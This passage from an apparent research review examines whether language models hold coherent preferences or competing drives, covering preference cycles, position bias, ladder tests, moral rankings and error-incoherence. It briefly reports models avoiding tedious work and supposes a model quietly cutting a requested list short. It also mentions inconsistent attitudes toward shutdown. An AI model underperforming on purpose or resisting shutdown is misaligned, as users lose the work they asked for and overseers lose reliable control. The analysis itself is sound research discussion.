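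On the Quora questions, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the share of circular triples was −0.67, and it stayed negative when the researchers replaced the capability index with six other measures, including the models' release dates.

Position bias complicates this result too. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever piece of work came first by odds of about 257 to 1. When researchers randomise the order and a model nearly always takes the first option, its recorded preferences are nearly random and will contain many cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened slightly to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, removing the seven most biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to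 chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That makes sense for someone worried about a model being exploited, since a trader could take advantage of position bias by controlling the order of the offers. The filtered results are more useful for testing whether a model has competing drives, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a drive towards any outcome.

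The effect of capability is also hard to separate from the effect of reasoning before answering, because the six strongest models could all reason first and the six weakest all answered without reasoning. Models that reasoned first had much less position bias than those that didn't, averaging 94 points against 230 on the Quora questions and 101 against 417 on the professional tasks.

These preferences show why consistency is little evidence for or against modules. The researchers scored features of questions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a difference in points translates into a chance of winning. A question that gave the model a lot of room to be helpful gained 204 points over one that gave it little, and a question whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't welcome lost 310. So a question with both features should score 106 points less than a question with neither, and the model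 should choose it about 35% of the time. The two features have opposite effects, but their weights are fixed. The same numbers could come from one learned standard for good questions, or from a part that favors helping and a part that favors avoiding awkwardness, with an arbitrator that adds up their scores.

Models also avoided tedium. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two jobs when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability, even though developers have good reason to want models that will do tedious work. The aversion to tedium might be a drive that conflicts with helpfulness, or it might be one preference among others in a single ranking. Stronger evidence of conflict would be a model that agreed to sort 160 words and tried hard to please the user in every other way,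 but kept cutting the list short.

### Slightly better options

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may fail when the outcomes change a little. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with "ladders". They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a model write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property, such as the quality of a generator. If a model prefers one rung of a ladder to an unrelated statement, it should prefer every higher rung to that statement too. The researchers discarded 46 ladders that failed checks on the order of their rungs, then compared every rung of the remaining 100 with 30 unrelated statements. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the two options in each order.

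A ladder passes against a statement if the share of choices it wins never falls from one rung to the next. Shares of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% would pass, but replacing the 65 with 45 would make the ladder fail. Across 16 model versions, ladders passed an average of only 59.5% of these tests. The models picked the higher rung 97.3% of the time when they compared two rungs of the same ladder, but they didn't reliably apply that ranking when choosing between a rung and something else.

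The table gives the share of comparisons that passed for models tested both ways.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. This is true of the GPT-5.4 family, where the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score. The evidence against an effect of scale is a bit more general. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' study, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did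 with reasoning.

The pass rate can be both too strict and too lenient. One changed answer out of 140 can make a ladder fail, and most of the failing ladders still rose overall. But a model that always rejected the ladder, however good the rung, would pass, because the ladder's win rate would be 0% at all seven rungs. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons with reasoning, while GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning showed one in 86%. A high score can therefore reflect a model whose choices hardly depend on the property that changed. Ignoring the rungs can still be sensible, since no improvement to a generator may be worth as much as a human life.

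The ladders and the earlier results are easier to reconcile than they seem. A random triple from Mazeika and colleagues' list might contain a parrot, a fall in world poverty and a legal right for AIs, which are different enough that even a rough ranking can order them. Neighbouring rungs on a ladder are harder to rank consistently because they are close together. Someone who can easily rank a bicycle, a car and a house may still be inconsistent about which of two similar bicycles they would swap for a washing machine.

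Some of the failures may also be gaps in the models' preferences rather than contradictions. If a model can't compare personal freedom with money but has to choose one, small differences in wording may decide the answer, and a better rung won't necessarily win. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That would fit Heylighen's view that models acquire conflicting preferences from many writers. But the evidence is limited, because only three of the 100 ladders were about personal freedom and only one was about religion.

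Choices about money are simpler to test because researchers can state the options exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models never systematically chose an investment that was worse in both respects, and their preferences were transitive in 86% to 100% of the triples tested. A simple utility function, expected return minus a penalty for risk, described most of the models well, though the size of the penalty varied. According to the fitted functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would choose a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30% over an 8% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while GPT-4o would choose the 8% return.

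Yet adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly models preferred one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means the extra option has no effect, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This looks more like Byrnes's plates than a struggle between drives. The extra option would reverse a choice only when the original two were nearly equal, so a model's preferences can stay in the same order even when their strength changes.

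### Ranking seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, came closest to testing whether a model has several value systems that take turns. They gave five models short descriptions of acts that each violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the model had to say which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything, so they didn't need to ask the identical question more than once, but the models couldn't reason before answering.

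In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the model's favoured answer for every pair. Wasson and colleagues stress how many sets failed, but coin tosses for the 21 pairs would form a ranking only about once in 400 sets. But the rankings were seldom firm. The model gave every favoured answer a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

The researchers also tested whether each set could be a mixture of several rankings. For example, the robot's three heating plans beat one another in a circle under majority voting. If a randomly chosen part took control each evening, each plan would beat the next one in the circle on two evenings out of three. A mixture of three rankings fits those results, though no single ranking does. In any mixture of complete rankings, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, both must hold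 at least 80% of the time, so A has to beat C at least that often. If A beats C only half the time, the choices can't come from such a mixture.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Even those 13 may not involve more than one value system, because a model that always follows the same ranking also passes the test. These models therefore show little sign of switching at random between several complete moral outlooks. The test could still miss competing drives of another kind, because it assumes that the pair being compared doesn't affect which ranking the model follows. If a story about a betrayed friend activates one drive and a story about a desecrated church activates another, as Minsky or Heylighen might expect, the choices may fit no mixture.

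Much of the instability came from the order in which the two descriptions appeared. Swapping them changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok's ranking nearly reversed, with physical care falling from first place to second-last. A model that responded only to position would flip every answer after a swap, so this near-reversal suggests that position influenced Grok's answers more than moral content did.

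When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, most of the trouble disappeared. Four of the five models then had a single consistent ranking, with harm to people's bodies as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match any of the individual sets behind it. (The top and bottom places may also reflect severity, since people had rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty ones at every level.)

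Averaging is a reasonable way to cancel out position bias and find a model's general leanings, but a poor way to look for competing drives. Suppose thrift controls the robot on 70% of evenings and always makes it choose 17 degrees over 20 and 20 over 22, while obedience controls it on the rest and makes it choose the reverse. In the pooled record, the robot chooses the cooler setting 70% of the time in every comparison. A utility function with some randomness fits that record well and describes one mildly thrifty robot. Since Mazeika and colleagues also pooled answers, their fitted functions can't distinguish a single noisy value system from two firm ones that alternate.

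### Errors that vary from run to run

Unlike all these studies, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between attempts. This measure doesn't involve preferences. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

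Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question, dividing them into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4.

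As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed the same or became somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. The larger model has less than half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.67 instead of 0.50. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

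The trend was steadier in small models trained to imitate a program moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several attempts reduces variance. If squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, averaging eight independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to a third. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

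Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will fail more through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that bias on a science question usually reflects ignorance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction isn't trying to be wrong, so the balance of bias and variance in such mistakes is little evidence of whether a model's goals would be stable. A defender of the study replied that a very capable system with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, so a high share of variance is at least some evidence against that danger. This reply is reasonable for errors in what a model is trying to do, but the experiments mostly measured errors in what it knows or can work out. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which open-ended goals lack.

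Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't entirely remove the effect of difficulty either. Another critic suggested that a short argument may support only one or two plausible wrong answers, whereas a long one can support many. On a physics question with an obvious trap, for example, nearly everyone who answers quickly and wrongly would fall into the trap, while people who think for longer would make a variety of algebra mistakes. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of who was answering it.

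The measure also combines failures with different causes. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Minsky would describe this as one agent taking control from another. The measure would count the distraction as variance, along with careless arithmetic and lucky guesses, if it happened only on some runs, and as bias if it happened on every run. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt, which could mean that several attitudes to shutdown compete inside it, or only that it has no settled attitude and makes one up each time.

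In a survey that the researchers cite, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But people may call a large company incoherent because it pursues many goals at once, even if those goals don't conflict.

### What evidence of competing drives would look like

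Suppose the owner of the household robot makes the same request on twenty equally cold evenings. If the robot chooses 20 degrees every time, we can't tell from its choices whether it has one value system or competing drives that have settled on a bargain. If its settings are scattered evenly around 20, it may just be noisy. If it chooses 17 on twelve evenings and 22 on the other eight, that would more strongly suggest competing drives.

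An agent with a single utility function could still produce that record if it valued 17 and 22 exactly equally and picked at random. To check, the owner could make 22 slightly more attractive, perhaps with a slightly cheaper gas tariff for that setting. An indifferent agent would then choose 22 every time, but an agent with competing drives for thrift and obedience would probably keep alternating. An agent that couldn't compare the two settings might also ignore the small improvement, but it would have no reason to turn the heating up at nine and down at half past when nothing had changed. Repeated, costly reversals of the robot's own decisions would therefore be stronger evidence of competing drives than alternation between evenings.

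Even reversals could come from a faulty memory, a habit, or a single evaluator that responds to different features at different times. Ablation would help rule these out. If thrift is a separate drive, disabling it should eliminate the evenings at 17 and leave those at 22 unchanged.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by gradually strengthening one of its persona features and giving it the same moral choices at each step. If the personas blend, the weight the model gives honesty relative to loyalty, for example, should shift gradually. If they compete, its answers should keep following the same two rankings, and only the share following each should change. The researchers would need to analyze each run and each order of presentation separately. Repeating the experiment on models of different sizes would show whether switching between rankings becomes rarer as capability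 grows, as the argument for merging predicts.
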